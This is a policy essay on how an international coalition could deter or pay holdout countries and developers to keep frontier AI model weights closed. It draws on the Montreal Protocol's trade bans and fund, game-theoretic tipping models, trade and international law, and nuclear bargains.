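Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote their proposal for a race to superintelligence, and it suits an open release even less well. A saboteur can ruin a training run, but the finished weights of a model like Kimi K3 fit on one ordinary hard disk, so the developer can keep copies in several cities. News of an attack might also lead the developer to publish at once. Improvements made by fine-tuning, as with GLM-5.3, don't need the giant training run that a foreign intelligence service would be watching for.

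In 2025, MIRI researchers published a draft international agreement that goes further than most governments would accept. It would ban developing superintelligence and let members take "protective actions" against a state that pursued it, even one that had never joined. Members would normally have to try milder steps such as sanctions first. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project through cyber operations, seize its chips or destroy its facilities.

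The draft is about preventing superintelligence, which MIRI's researchers think would probably cause human extinction. Its reasoning does not apply to a model that makes hospital break-ins easier. A threat to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country over such a model would be so disproportionate that nobody would believe it. Even a successful strike would destroy buildings and chips but leave the released model in circulation. If force has any role, it is to stop training that could itself cause a catastrophe, before that training finishes.

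### What international law allows

A treaty cannot impose duties on a state that has not accepted it, so what the members may do about a holdout's release depends on the kind of measure:

- Unfriendly but lawful acts need no prior wrong by the target. Members can generally stop selling chips to a country or keep its software out of government offices, as long as their trade agreements allow it.
- Countermeasures are acts that would otherwise break an obligation to the target, such as suspending a treaty. They are lawful only in answer to the target's own breach, and they must be proportionate. Publication alone would hardly qualify.
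- The UN Charter forbids both the use and the threat of force, except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. China and the United States can each veto such an authorisation.

Publishing weights is not an armed attack, so supporters of force would have to claim self-defence against a danger that has not yet materialised, a doctrine that many states reject. The UN Charter also prohibits threats of force, so a coalition could not lawfully threaten a strike to deter a release either. The law on cyber sabotage below the level of force is less settled, but such sabotage may still violate the other state's sovereignty.

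Members also have to follow their own laws. The November rule took effect without a period for public comment, under a 2018 law on export controls. If courts struck down a penalty after a year, the coalition would lose more credibility than it gained by acting fast.

### Whether coercion hardens a holdout

Critics object that threats make a holdout more determined. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued in July that shutting China out only pushes it to build its own technology. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) adds that a crackdown would undo progress in safety talks with Beijing and put American researchers at a disadvantage, because developers elsewhere would keep using Chinese models.

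Good evidence supports the warning about retaliation. On 8 June the US Defense Department added Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies. Two weeks later China announced restrictions on 56 American entities, probably in response, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026). The suspended ownership rule and the unpublished DeepSeek listing suggest that such pressure also works on Washington. A coalition considering a penalty should therefore ask how much retaliation its weakest member could bear.

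The prediction about safety talks has been less accurate. The two governments announced their AI dialogue in September, after the July threats, and had held a first session by early November, according to China's Commerce Ministry. But Washington had not carried out its threats against Moonshot, so this is weak evidence of what real sanctions would do.

Huang is probably right about self-sufficiency in the long run, but chip controls can still delay a developer for several years while its country builds an industry to replace the imports. That may be enough for a coalition that needs a year to prepare defences. If the coalition wants a ceiling to last ten years, however, the controls could leave it facing a rival that no longer depends on any of its members.

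Defiance also raises the penalty needed to deter a release. If the threat makes publishing a matter of national pride and raises its value from $1 billion to $1.5 billion, a penalty with a 30 percent chance of being imposed must exceed $5 billion. If the home government then compensates the company for half its losses, the penalty must exceed $10 billion, three times the original figure.

A coalition can limit this effect by warning the developer and its government privately, before anyone announces a release date. The warning should name the capability that would trigger the penalty and leave distillation, chip smuggling and trade to other negotiations. Moonshot could not have satisfied Washington in July by delaying the weights. A developer that receives a narrow warning in time can postpone a release for further testing, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, without appearing to give in.

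## Use trade measures against countries that stay outside

Washington threatened one company, Moonshot, days before a release. A treaty can act years before anyone in a country has a model to release, by making it costly for the whole country to stay outside. The best-known treaty to do this is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals. Industry used them in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans until scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light.

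### What the Montreal Protocol restricts

The trade rules are in Article 4. In the original text, UNEP's *Article 4* of 1987 (UNEP is the United Nations Environment Programme), most deadlines run from the treaty's entry into force on 1 January 1989. The amended text from UNEP gives these dates for the first group of chemicals:

| Trade with non-members | Rule | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Importing the chemicals | Banned | From 1 January 1990 |
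| Exporting the chemicals | Banned | From 1 January 1993 |
| Importing products that contain them | Banned once members have agreed a list | List due by 1 January 1992, ban within a year of its taking effect |
| Importing products made with them but not containing them | Members decide whether a ban is feasible | By 1 January 1994 |

At first the export ban applied only to developing-country members, but it now applies to all members. Members must also discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals and may not provide new subsidies for these exports. Technology for recycling or replacing the chemicals is exempt.

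Customs officers can test a refrigerator for the CFCs it contains, but a circuit board cleaned with a CFC solvent may contain none. In November 1993 the members decided that a ban on products made with CFCs but not containing them was "not feasible" for the time being, according to UNEP's *Decision V/17*. The decision gives no reasons, but the economist Scott Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that experts had found the ban impracticable, and that members never adopted it and turned out not to need it.

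Article 4 treats countries according to their conduct more than their signature. Members may trade normally with a non-member if they find that it fully complies with the controls and has supplied the data to show it. A member that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-member for that chemical, so a country that joins early still faces trade measures if it rejects controls added later.

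Membership grew from 46 countries, including all the major producers, to every country in the world by 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. The trade rules were meant to draw countries in and to stop production from moving to those that stayed out. According to Brack's study of these rules, negotiators later disagreed about which aim had mattered more.

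### How participation tips

Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, attributes this growth to trade bans, which change each country's incentives. A country would otherwise do best by letting others give up CFCs, but with the bans in place it prefers to join if enough others have. Each new member shrinks the market open to those outside, until staying out costs more than it saves.

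*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) gives a model for calculating when this happens. Suppose ten identical countries each gain 1 from open trade with each of the others. Staying outside saves a country 4, after subtracting the value of the protection its own restraint would have given it. Members trade only with members, and outsiders only with outsiders. If k of the other nine have joined, a country gets k − 4 by joining and 9 − k by staying outside. Both figures leave out the protection it gets from the others' restraint, which is the same either way.

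| Other countries that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying outside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 9 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 5 | 0 |

The tipping point is seven members, after which each of the remaining three countries does better by joining. In general, if there are N countries, staying outside saves a country s, and trade with each partner is worth v, a country joins when the number of other members exceeds (N − 1)/2 + s/(2v), which is 6.5 here. If s is more than v(N − 1), which is 9 here, no number of members is enough.

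Below the tipping number, the same trade bans discourage countries from joining. The first country to join loses all its trade. A country should join only if it thinks each of the others is more than 72 percent likely to join.

A minimum number of ratifications solves this problem. Suppose the treaty takes effect only when seven countries have ratified it. Until then, a country that has ratified has no obligations and loses no trade, so it can safely ratify early. Once the seventh ratifies, the other three want to follow. A minimum of four would be a mistake, because each of the four would get −1 by staying and 6 by leaving. Eight is safer than seven, because with exactly seven members each would still do slightly better by leaving.

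To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. The share of consumption was the more important condition, because trade restrictions by eleven small countries would have put little pressure on those outside the treaty.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the idea on students in groups of five, who played for money and voted on whether to link trade to a shared benefit. In the version with small gains from trade, all 20 groups tried the link when one vote was enough to impose it, but fewer than half managed to cooperate. When the link needed four votes and bound those who had voted for it, only three quarters of the groups tried it, but those groups did cooperate. Governments may behave differently from students, but the failures came from the uncertainty that the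 theory predicts. A coalition whose members impose trade restrictions one by one, without requiring a minimum number to take part, is likely to have the same problem.

The treaty itself also provides some evidence. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, used ratification dates to estimate whether countries influenced one another. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, Wagner showed that early ratifications caused later ones because of the trade restriction.

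### Other reasons the Protocol succeeded

The treaty had other advantages besides trade bans. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists a danger that was easy to explain (skin cancer), strong agreement among scientists, reasonable substitutes, and benefits that exceeded the costs for most countries. For some influential states, the benefits were large enough to justify acting alone. Barrett also calls the starting conditions unusually favourable. He points out that the companies making CFCs were the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed.

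The United States, which did not need a trade threat to accept the Montreal Protocol on ozone, shows how much these conditions matter. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) opens with President Reagan welcoming the Senate's unanimous approval of that treaty. It contrasts this with a later statement that opposed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, citing harm to the economy and a 95–0 Senate vote.

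India was planning to expand its production and use of CFCs, so it needed a reason to join the Montreal Protocol, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. But by the time it joined, rich members had also agreed to pay developing countries' costs, so we can't tell how much the trade measures and the money each influenced its decision.

These explanations are more complementary than competing. Cheap substitutes reduce what a country saves by staying outside, which lowers the tipping number. In the ten-country example, a saving of 1 instead of 4 lowers it from seven to six, while a saving of 8 raises it to nine, so that each country waits for all the others. Cheap substitutes made it possible for trade bans to work, and the bans then probably brought in the remaining countries. A coalition that copied only the bans could face a tipping number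 too high to reach.

### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) tested a related design on a 15-region computer model of the world economy. Club members adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, including goods unrelated to carbon. He tried tariffs from 0 to 10 percent.

Without a tariff, no region joined the club at any carbon price. At $25 a ton, a 3 percent tariff was enough to capture all the potential gains. At $50, it took a tariff of about 5 percent. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff did not bring everyone in, because cutting emissions was so expensive that most regions preferred to pay the tariff. With medium tariffs, the world's average carbon price was lower when the club required $100 than when it required $50. An AI coalition could make the same mistake if it backed a strict limit with a mild penalty.

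Countries that stay outside do much less damage to climate policy than to a weakest-link good. In Nordhaus's model, with a $50 carbon price and a 6 percent tariff, two regions stayed outside the climate club, and it still produced gains of $228 billion a year. An AI agreement with two countries outside it could provide almost no protection if either had a company ready to release a frontier model openly. Nordhaus did not model harms that become catastrophic past some threshold, and he warns that they would raise different design problems.

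He also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt this, because a country that faces a tariff usually gains by imposing its own. In the ten-country example, members also lose their trade with outsiders. If members could restrict outsiders' trade without losing any trade themselves, joining would always be worth 5 and the tipping number would fall from seven to five. With retaliation, a coalition therefore has to recruit two more countries before the rest follow.

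### What an AI coalition could withhold

Losing export markets cost CFC makers money, but a company that gives its weights away has no sales of them to lose, and downloads don't pass through customs. The rules on products carry over only in part. A member could keep an online service that runs a forbidden model off its market, just as it could a refrigerator that contains CFCs. Software written with the model's help is more like a circuit board made using CFCs, because the finished program may contain no sign of which model was used.

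The coalition would therefore have to restrict something else that holdouts need:

| What members withhold | Main suppliers | Could China do without it? | Which members pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | American designers, Taiwanese factories, South Korean memory makers | Only at a slower pace | Chip companies |
| Chipmaking tools | The Netherlands, Japan, the United States | Not yet for the most advanced chips | Toolmakers with large Chinese sales |
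| Cloud services | American companies and data centres across Asia | Partly, using its own data centres | Data centres that lose tenants |
| Investment | American, European and Gulf investors | Largely, as its best developers can raise money at home | Investors |
| Market access | Every member | Largely, for developers that earn little abroad | Customers who lose cheap services |

These measures take effect at different speeds. Members can cut off cloud services within weeks, but a ban on chipmaking tools slows work on factories that would not have opened for years. Chips last for several years, so holdouts could stockpile them if members announced a restriction long before it started.

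Chips are easier to restrict than CFCs were, because making them takes a long chain of steps. An advanced chip needs Dutch lithography machines, a factory that can use them and high-speed memory. If every supplier of one of these inputs refuses to sell, suppliers of the others don't need to refuse. But if three companies make the memory and only two refuse, the buyer can turn to the third. The entry-into-force clause should therefore name all the suppliers of at least one essential input instead of requiring a certain number of countries to join.

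With those suppliers inside, most countries would have good reason to join. Malaysia and Brazil, for example, have no developers on the list of likely releasers, so they would give up little by accepting the limit and would keep their access to chips. Having such countries as members would make it harder for a developer to move its work to a country without rules, much as Article 4 aimed to stop CFC production from moving. But it would not stop releases from China, which has eight of the nine developers that an agreement among American companies leaves out.

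Trade measures put less pressure on China because American rules already deny it many of these goods. Suppose full access to advanced chips is worth 10 to China, and existing controls have taken away 7. The coalition can threaten only the remaining 3, unless China would regain the 7 by joining. The United States imposed the controls partly to slow China's military, so it may refuse to lift them in return for a promise about open weights. When the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, by contrast, non-members still had a normal trade in CFCs to lose.

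### Punishing a country for one company's release

Article 4 penalises a government for staying outside and ignoring the controls, not for one factory's violation. If an AI coalition restricted trade with a country after any release from it, a government that had tried to stop the release would suffer as much as one that had ordered it. Anonymously posted weights might not be traceable to any country. A rival could also make a release appear to come from a country it wanted punished.

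A more workable test is whether a country requires a permit to publish models above the limit and enforces that requirement. With an exemption like the one in Article 4, the coalition could treat China as compliant even if it signed nothing. Chinese ministries would first have to replace the automatic licence in their October draft with a real review and refuse to license models above the limit. Beijing would find this easier to accept than joining an American-led agreement.

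The test also puts pressure on the government, which can stop the release. Suppose losing access to chips would cost a country $20 billion a year, and a company there would earn $1 billion a year from publishing. The government could fully compensate the company for keeping the model closed, and the country would still be $19 billion a year better off. If a release happens anyway, the restrictions should end once the country has adopted and enforced the permit rule, because permanent restrictions would give it no reason to do so.

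Barrett points out that trade restrictions must also apply to members that break the rules, or countries will join to escape the restrictions and then do nothing. For AI, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would have to restrict supplies to the United States if Washington let an American company publish a model above the limit, and few people would believe they would do it. Unless the members find a penalty they would actually impose on Washington, China can reasonably regard the clause as a disguised chip embargo.

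### What trade law allows

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which include the United States and China, have promised to treat one another's goods equally and generally not to ban imports or exports. The exceptions cover measures necessary to protect human life or health and measures a country considers necessary for its essential security. A country restricting trade in chips would naturally cite the security exception. But in 2019 a WTO panel ruled, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, that governments do not have the final say on whether it applies.

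A tariff on a country's clothing or cars because it allows open release would be much harder to defend, since those goods have nothing to do with the danger. Nordhaus concedes that his uniform tariff conflicts with existing law. He wants amendments that would permit it and forbid retaliation, but China could refuse such changes for AI. Trade measures in other environmental agreements are more closely related to the problem being addressed. *Non party trade provisions in multilateral environmental agreements* includes a rule proposed for a plastics treaty, which would cover imports of plastic materials, products and waste from non-members.

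A member's rules for its own market are most likely to survive a legal challenge if they apply to everyone. MacCarthy's proposal to make safety compliance a condition of selling any model in the United States would treat American and Chinese models alike, whereas a ban on all services from non-member countries would discriminate by country of origin. Barrett and Dannenberg also read past WTO rulings as more favourable to joint efforts than to one country acting alone, which is another reason to put the restrictions in a treaty.

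Legal permission can make a threat more believable. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the WTO ruled against them. The European Union prepared lawful counter-tariffs on products such as citrus fruit from Florida, a closely contested state in the next presidential election. As Barrett recounts, President George W. Bush dropped the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were to start. The European Union could rely on a promise the United States had made when it joined the WTO, whereas a coalition has no such promise from a country that never accepted its limit.

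### How a rival bloc would change the calculation

Outsiders can also trade with one another, so one large country that stays out may be enough to keep the rest out. Suppose trade with one of the ten countries is worth 4 to each of the others, while trade with any other country is still worth 1. If the large country stays out, there is no tipping number, because even when all eight other ordinary countries have joined, the last one gets 4 whether it joins or stays outside. If the large country joins, five ordinary members are enough to bring in the rest.

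China could offer countries outside the coalition models, training and data centres through its existing World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. It could also answer a chip ban with restrictions on goods unrelated to AI, such as the rare-earth metals it refines for most of the world. A Southeast Asian country that trades more with China than with the coalition might then stay out even if it liked the limit.

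For now, China could offer such a bloc plenty of free models but few chips to run them on, because Huawei produces far less computing power than Nvidia. The coalition's bargaining position will weaken as that gap closes. Trade measures, like chip controls in general, therefore suit a limit of two or three years better than one meant to last ten.

Barrett also doubts that severe trade restrictions would seem legitimate if other countries thought the agreement unfair. Xi's warning about unequal access to AI is aimed at governments that might think this. If a few chip-producing countries decide who may have advanced AI, many others will see the safety argument as an excuse, and the rival bloc will recruit them more easily.

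### Which conditions of the ozone case hold for AI

| What helped the Montreal Protocol | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|
| Customs officers could stop the harmful good | No, people download weights |
| Members controlled goods that outsiders needed | Yes for advanced chips and tools, though less each year |
| All the major producers joined at the start | Only if both the United States and China join |
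| Cheap substitutes existed | Partly, as weaker open models and closed services meet many needs |
| Producers could profit from the replacement | Partly, as a developer can sell access instead of publishing |
| The restrictions benefited the members that imposed them | Yes for market access, no for chips |
| Each country that joined reduced the harm | Much less, since one release can supply everyone |
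| Every country expected to suffer without a treaty | Plausible for pandemics, disputed for most other harms |

Measurement is also harder for AI models. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* stresses that the treaty's commitments were measurable. Members add up what they produce and import, subtract what they export, and weight each chemical by the damage it does. They could not do the same calculation for a model that anyone can copy. A coalition could count permits, refusals and published models, but it would still need capability tests to know which models exceed the limit.

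In *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, Barrett and his co-authors argue for separate climate agreements on individual industries, each with its own link to trade. For AI, the best candidate is a limit on releasing models that could help someone make a pandemic virus, because China has as much to fear from a pandemic as any other country. China would gain little by staying outside, so a modest trade penalty might be enough. The penalty could be losing access to advanced chips. A country that complied on biology would keep that access, even if its companies went on publishing strong hacking models. The coalition would then need another way to discourage those models, because threatening to cut off chips over hacking as well would break its promise.

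## Pay or persuade possible holdouts to join

A coalition can reward countries for joining as well as penalize them for staying out. Economists call money, technology or access given for this purpose a transfer. Montreal Protocol members used transfers alongside their trade bans. If an AI coalition threatens to cut off chips only over the release of pandemic-capable models, it might use transfers to keep strong hacking models closed.

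### When paying another country serves the payer

In 1990 the economist Simon Vicary showed that a rich country can gain by helping a poor one contribute to a weakest-link good. *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007) quotes him as writing that such payments can "involve no altruism on the part of donors".

Suppose a rich country has wealth of 10 and a poor one has 2. Each splits its wealth between its own consumption, c, and a shared good, whose level, G, is the smaller of the two contributions. Each country's score is √(c × G). The poor country does best by contributing 1, half its wealth. The rich country has no reason to contribute more than that, so it consumes 9 and scores 3. If the rich country first gives the poor one 2, the poor country has 4 and contributes 2. The rich country matches this, consumes 6 and scores about 3.5, while the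 poor country's score rises from 1 to 2. In this example, the rich country gains from giving only if the poor one starts with less than a third of their combined wealth.

Lei and colleagues tested the theoretical prediction that cash and aid in kind should often work equally well, using 140 students who played in pairs for money. Aid in kind produced more of the shared good when the gap in wealth was large, and cash produced more when it was small. Donors could not attach conditions, so recipients could spend cash on themselves. This suggests that a member too poor to guard its model's weights against theft should get secure servers and trained staff rather than cash, which it could spend on training a stronger model.

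Unlike the poor country, a company that wants to publish can afford to hold back, but it expects to gain more by releasing.

### Why countries that want different limits need transfers

Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology*, work out which agreements would last. In their model, each country's benefit depends on the lowest contribution anyone makes, and its cost depends on its own contribution. Countries first decide whether to join. Members then choose the contributions that are best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses the contribution that is best for itself.

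Countries need an agreement only if they want different levels. Without transfers, no agreement can raise the level above what the least willing country wants, because that country would do better by leaving. With transfers, each member gets at least what it would have had outside, and the members share whatever is left. This works if the countries that benefit from the agreement would lose more by leaving than the reluctant ones would gain.

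For example, let a country's payoff be bQ − Q²/2, where Q is the common level of restraint and b is the level the country would choose for everyone. Here are two groups of four countries:

| Levels the countries want | Level without an agreement | Level if all four join | Total gain | Can transfers keep all four in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 and 7 | 3 | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| 1, 5, 5 and 5 | 1 | 4 | 18 | No |

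In the first group, each reluctant country would gain 0.5 by leaving and the keen country would lose 3.5, so the keen country can easily pay the others to stay. In the second group, the reluctant country would gain 4.5 by leaving. Each of the others would lose only about 0.4, because the remaining three would still keep the level at 3.7. Together they would pay at most 1.2 to prevent it from leaving, though all of them want the agreement. A deal between the reluctant country and one of the others would last, and it would raise the level from 1 to 3. A single determined payer can therefore do better than a large group whose members rely on one another to pay.

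Caparrós and Finus find that this pattern holds generally. Agreements are easiest to sustain when one country wants much more restraint than the rest, and hardest when one country wants much less. The agreements that are easiest to sustain also tend to produce the smallest gains, as in the table.

A holdout that profits from releasing is that hardest case, and it violates several of the model's assumptions. The model assumes every country wants some restraint, but such a holdout may want none. The model also assumes a country's cost of holding back depends only on its own choice, but in the AI market a release can be worth more when other developers hold back. The payment needed may therefore rise as the coalition grows.

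The model also assumes that every country's payoffs are known, but a holdout can exaggerate how much it needs to join. In the earlier three-actor example, A needed a little more than 5 to hold back, and its restraint was worth 14 to B and C together. A could claim to need 13, and B and C could not easily disprove it.

Nobody knows exactly how much restraint is enough. In the experiments in *All It Takes Is One* (2021), this kind of uncertainty hurt cooperation on weakest-link goods, but not on goods where contributions add up. Non-binding pledges improved cooperation, particularly on weakest-link goods. A coalition could therefore ask possible holdouts for public pledges before it negotiates payments.

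### The ozone fund

China and India would not sign the Montreal Protocol without financial and technical help. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, attributes much of the treaty's success to the negotiations that produced this help. Under the 1990 deal, as Dialogue Earth describes it, rich countries would eliminate CFCs during the 1990s, developing countries would follow ten years later, and rich countries would pay into a Multilateral Fund. The delay gave developing countries time to find money and introduce alternatives, according to edie's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs*.

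The Multilateral Fund was meant to cover the extra cost of complying, which UNEP's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990) called "all agreed incremental costs". According to the fund, its budget grew from $160 million for 1991–1993 to $965 million for 2024–2026. By 2025 it had paid out $3.9 billion. Its *Pioneering environmental change* reports projects in 144 countries and the complete phase-out of CFCs in the developing countries the fund serves.

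Two rules limited what a country could gain by making the problem worse. DeSombre (2000) explains in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that only developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year qualified for the special terms. The fund also did not pay to convert factories built after July 1995.

DeSombre worried that large developing countries might take the help and then refuse to phase out the chemicals, but this did not happen with CFCs. Donors were less reliable. France, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands fell behind on their early payments, according to India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines*. For 2027–2029, experts estimated that $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion was needed, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Members agreed on $695 million in November, and the Ozone Secretariat says $335 million of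 it was left over from earlier budgets. An AI holdout could therefore reasonably doubt a promise of ten years of payments.

The fund is now helping countries cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. Developing countries' production and use of HFCs began to fall in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). But reported emissions of HFC-23, one of these gases, do not match the amounts scientists measure in the air. An AI coalition could not use atmospheric measurements to detect secret copies of a model.

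### Two nuclear bargains

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it left nuclear weapons in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus as well as Russia. The US Congress set aside up to $400 million that year to help secure and dismantle them, and provided roughly as much in most years for the next two decades. The money paid for destroying missiles and silos, and related programmes gave weapons scientists civilian research grants so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. By the end of 1996, the three smaller states had sent all their warheads to Russia.

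Ukraine also received fuel for its power stations and a promise from the United States, Britain and Russia to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise when it seized Crimea in 2014, and again with its full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine had given up roughly 1,900 strategic warheads, though Moscow's control of the launch codes had limited their use to Ukraine. Even so, any country now offered security assurances for giving up a powerful technology will consider what happened to Ukraine.

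In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium programme under international inspection. In return, an American-led group would build it two nuclear power reactors that were poorly suited to making weapons, and supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. The reactors were expected to cost more than $4 billion, and South Korea and Japan were to pay for most of the construction.

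The freeze lasted eight years. The reactors fell far behind their 2003 target, and oil often arrived late. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, another route to a bomb, and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted its plutonium programme and tested a bomb in 2006.

The payments in the former Soviet states had a permanent result because the missiles were cut into pieces. Converting a CFC factory is also hard to undo. North Korea, however, was paid to leave its equipment idle and could restart it within months. An AI developer that agrees to keep a model closed can publish it in an afternoon, so the coalition should expect to pay in instalments and to stop as soon as the developer breaks the agreement.

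### What to offer

An offer works best if it replaces whatever the holdout hopes to gain by releasing its model. A company that releases models because it lacks chips may care little about a prize, and cash will not satisfy a government worried about dependence on America.

| Offer | What it replaces | Does it strengthen a rival? |
|---|---|---|
| **To states** | | |
| Advanced chips | The users a developer reaches by letting them run its model on their own hardware | Yes, more than any other offer |
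| Access to members' frontier models | Cheap AI for the country's industry | Somewhat, especially through distillation |
| A share of AI profits | Lost exports and tax revenue | Yes, if the state spends it on training |
| A seat in a joint project | Prestige and a say in how AI develops | Yes, because its staff learn the methods |
| Security assurances | Protection against a rival's lead | Very little |
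| **To firms** | | |
| Purchase contracts | Customers attracted by a free model | Somewhat, by paying for the next model |
| Prizes for safety or useful applications | Publicity and recruits | Little |
| Paid hosted access | Customers the firm cannot serve itself | Little, if the host controls the chips |
| Legal protection | None of the gains, but it makes holding back safer | Little |

A coalition could promise not to sanction a firm over past distillation if the firm keeps its model closed. This legal protection could have mattered in the dispute over Kimi K3, when Moonshot could expect much the same penalties whether or not it published the model. American companies whose models the firm had copied would object, and the promise should not cover future copying.

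With hosted access, data centres in member countries would run the holdout's model for paying customers, and the developer would keep most of the revenue. A developer short of chips could then earn money from a closed model, but it would have to trust the host not to copy the weights. The US government would have to license the service under its November rule on remote access, and the Chinese government might need to approve sending the weights abroad.

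### Whether to offer China chips

Chips are both the most valuable and the most dangerous thing a coalition could offer China. The case for withholding them is that Chinese developers would use them to train stronger models, some of which might help the military, and would be closer to the frontier if the deal failed.

The argument for offering chips is that a shortage of them gives developers a reason to publish their models, and that a developer that depends on foreign chips could lose its supply by publishing. More chips would also improve online services, which would help the government spread AI through Chinese industry even if the strongest models stayed closed.

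Renting chips reconciles the two arguments better than selling them. Suppose access is worth 3 a year to a developer for four years. If the coalition sells it chips at the start, the developer has the full 12 and loses none of it by publishing its model's weights. If the coalition rents it chips located abroad, the developer still has 9 to lose after the first year, because the host can cut off access the day the weights appear. The rental should cover serving users but not training. A host can often tell the two apart because large training runs keep thousands of chips exchanging data, though fine-tuning is harder to spot.

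American officials may still refuse, because even chips used only for serving models would free other chips in China for training. A small trial with one developer would show whether hosts can enforce the serving-only restriction before Washington gives up any important control.

### How a leader might reassure others

A limit on open release leaves the strongest closed models with their developers, most of them American. Some governments may support open release because they fear what the United States would do with its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper aims to reduce the risk that a frightened rival attacks first, but the same assurances could also make governments less afraid to join a limit.

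They identify two main obstacles. A country that would suffer badly for breaking a promise today may suffer hardly at all for breaking it once AI has made the country much richer and stronger. A country's intentions can also change, for instance after an election or if power makes its leaders more aggressive.

This is why many familiar signals fail. A public promise puts a country's reputation at risk, but a country that dominates the others may no longer care about its reputation. Spending money to show goodwill proves little, because an aggressive country would have even more reason to spend the same money to gain time.

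Patell and Guest think a deposit is more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But if attacking a rival were worth 100 to an aggressive American government and the chips were worth 10, the deposit would not deter the attack. Congress would be less likely to approve a bigger deposit, and a strong enough military might take the chips back by force.

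Washington could also try to make aggression impossible, for example by building models that refuse to help with it, but developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to verify that the known models refuse and that no secret model exists, which might require inspecting data centres across the United States.

More modest steps are possible now. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike and tighten the rules on reporting covert operations. Patell and Guest doubt that any one of these would be enough, but a rival unsure of American intentions may not need complete reassurance. If it thinks the chance of aggression is 20 percent and would accept 15 percent, several weak measures together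 might be enough. The measures may also only need to last until the rival catches up.

Many countries worry that Washington might cut off their access to closed models, as it did with two of Anthropic's in June 2026. The coalition could keep a copy of a strong model in a neutral country's data centre, under a contract that no single member can suspend. The copy would need excellent security, because a thief could publish it.

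### Hold-up, new threats and payments without end

Suppose a limit is worth $12 billion to its members, and any one of three holdouts can destroy it. Each holdout would settle for $2 billion, so the members could pay all three and still gain $6 billion. But each holdout also knows that its consent is worth the full $12 billion to the members, and if all three demand that much, the total is $36 billion. In general, if the benefit is worth V, n such holdouts can demand up to nV in total.

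Holdouts make this worse by waiting, because each wants to sign last. If the members pay two holdouts $2 billion each and cannot get the money back, the third can still demand almost $12 billion. The members would then have spent nearly $16 billion on something worth $12 billion.

A coalition can reduce these demands by making one offer to all the holdouts at once, with payments set by a published formula and made only if everyone signs. It can also negotiate with governments instead of firms. One deal with the Chinese government could cover six firms that regularly publish their models, each of which could otherwise hold out for more.

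The members' ability to protect themselves also caps what a holdout can charge. In Brooks's example, an islander who can wall off his own land would pay his neighbour no more than the cost of the extra dyke. If the members could get $9 billion of the $12 billion by spending $4 billion to secure their own networks, they would gain $5 billion without the limit, so they should pay no more than $7 billion for it.

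Payment can also create new threats. If the coalition pays $2 billion to anyone with a model above the limit, and training one costs $1 billion, investors will fund models just to collect the money. The Kyoto Protocol created a similar incentive by letting factories sell carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant. The credits sold for far more than it cost to destroy the gas, and evidence emerged that some factories produced more of the gas to earn credits. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

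One remedy is to copy the ozone fund's cut-off date for new factories. A coalition could pay only those developers that were already near the limit on a past date. It could also pay other countries for adopting and enforcing a permit rule, whether or not they have a strong model. A newcomer could still threaten to release a model, but the coalition could cite the cut-off when refusing to pay. The refusal would be believable only if members were willing to accept the release or had a penalty ready.

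Even an honest holdout can release its model at any time, so a single payment cannot ensure that the model stays closed. Suppose the developer would gain $2 billion by publishing and could earn 10 percent a year on that money. Keeping the model closed for good is as profitable as publishing only if the developer receives at least $200 million every year. If the money is paid at the end of each year, the developer would always lose the next payment by releasing the model.

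### Ask for a delay or for safeguards

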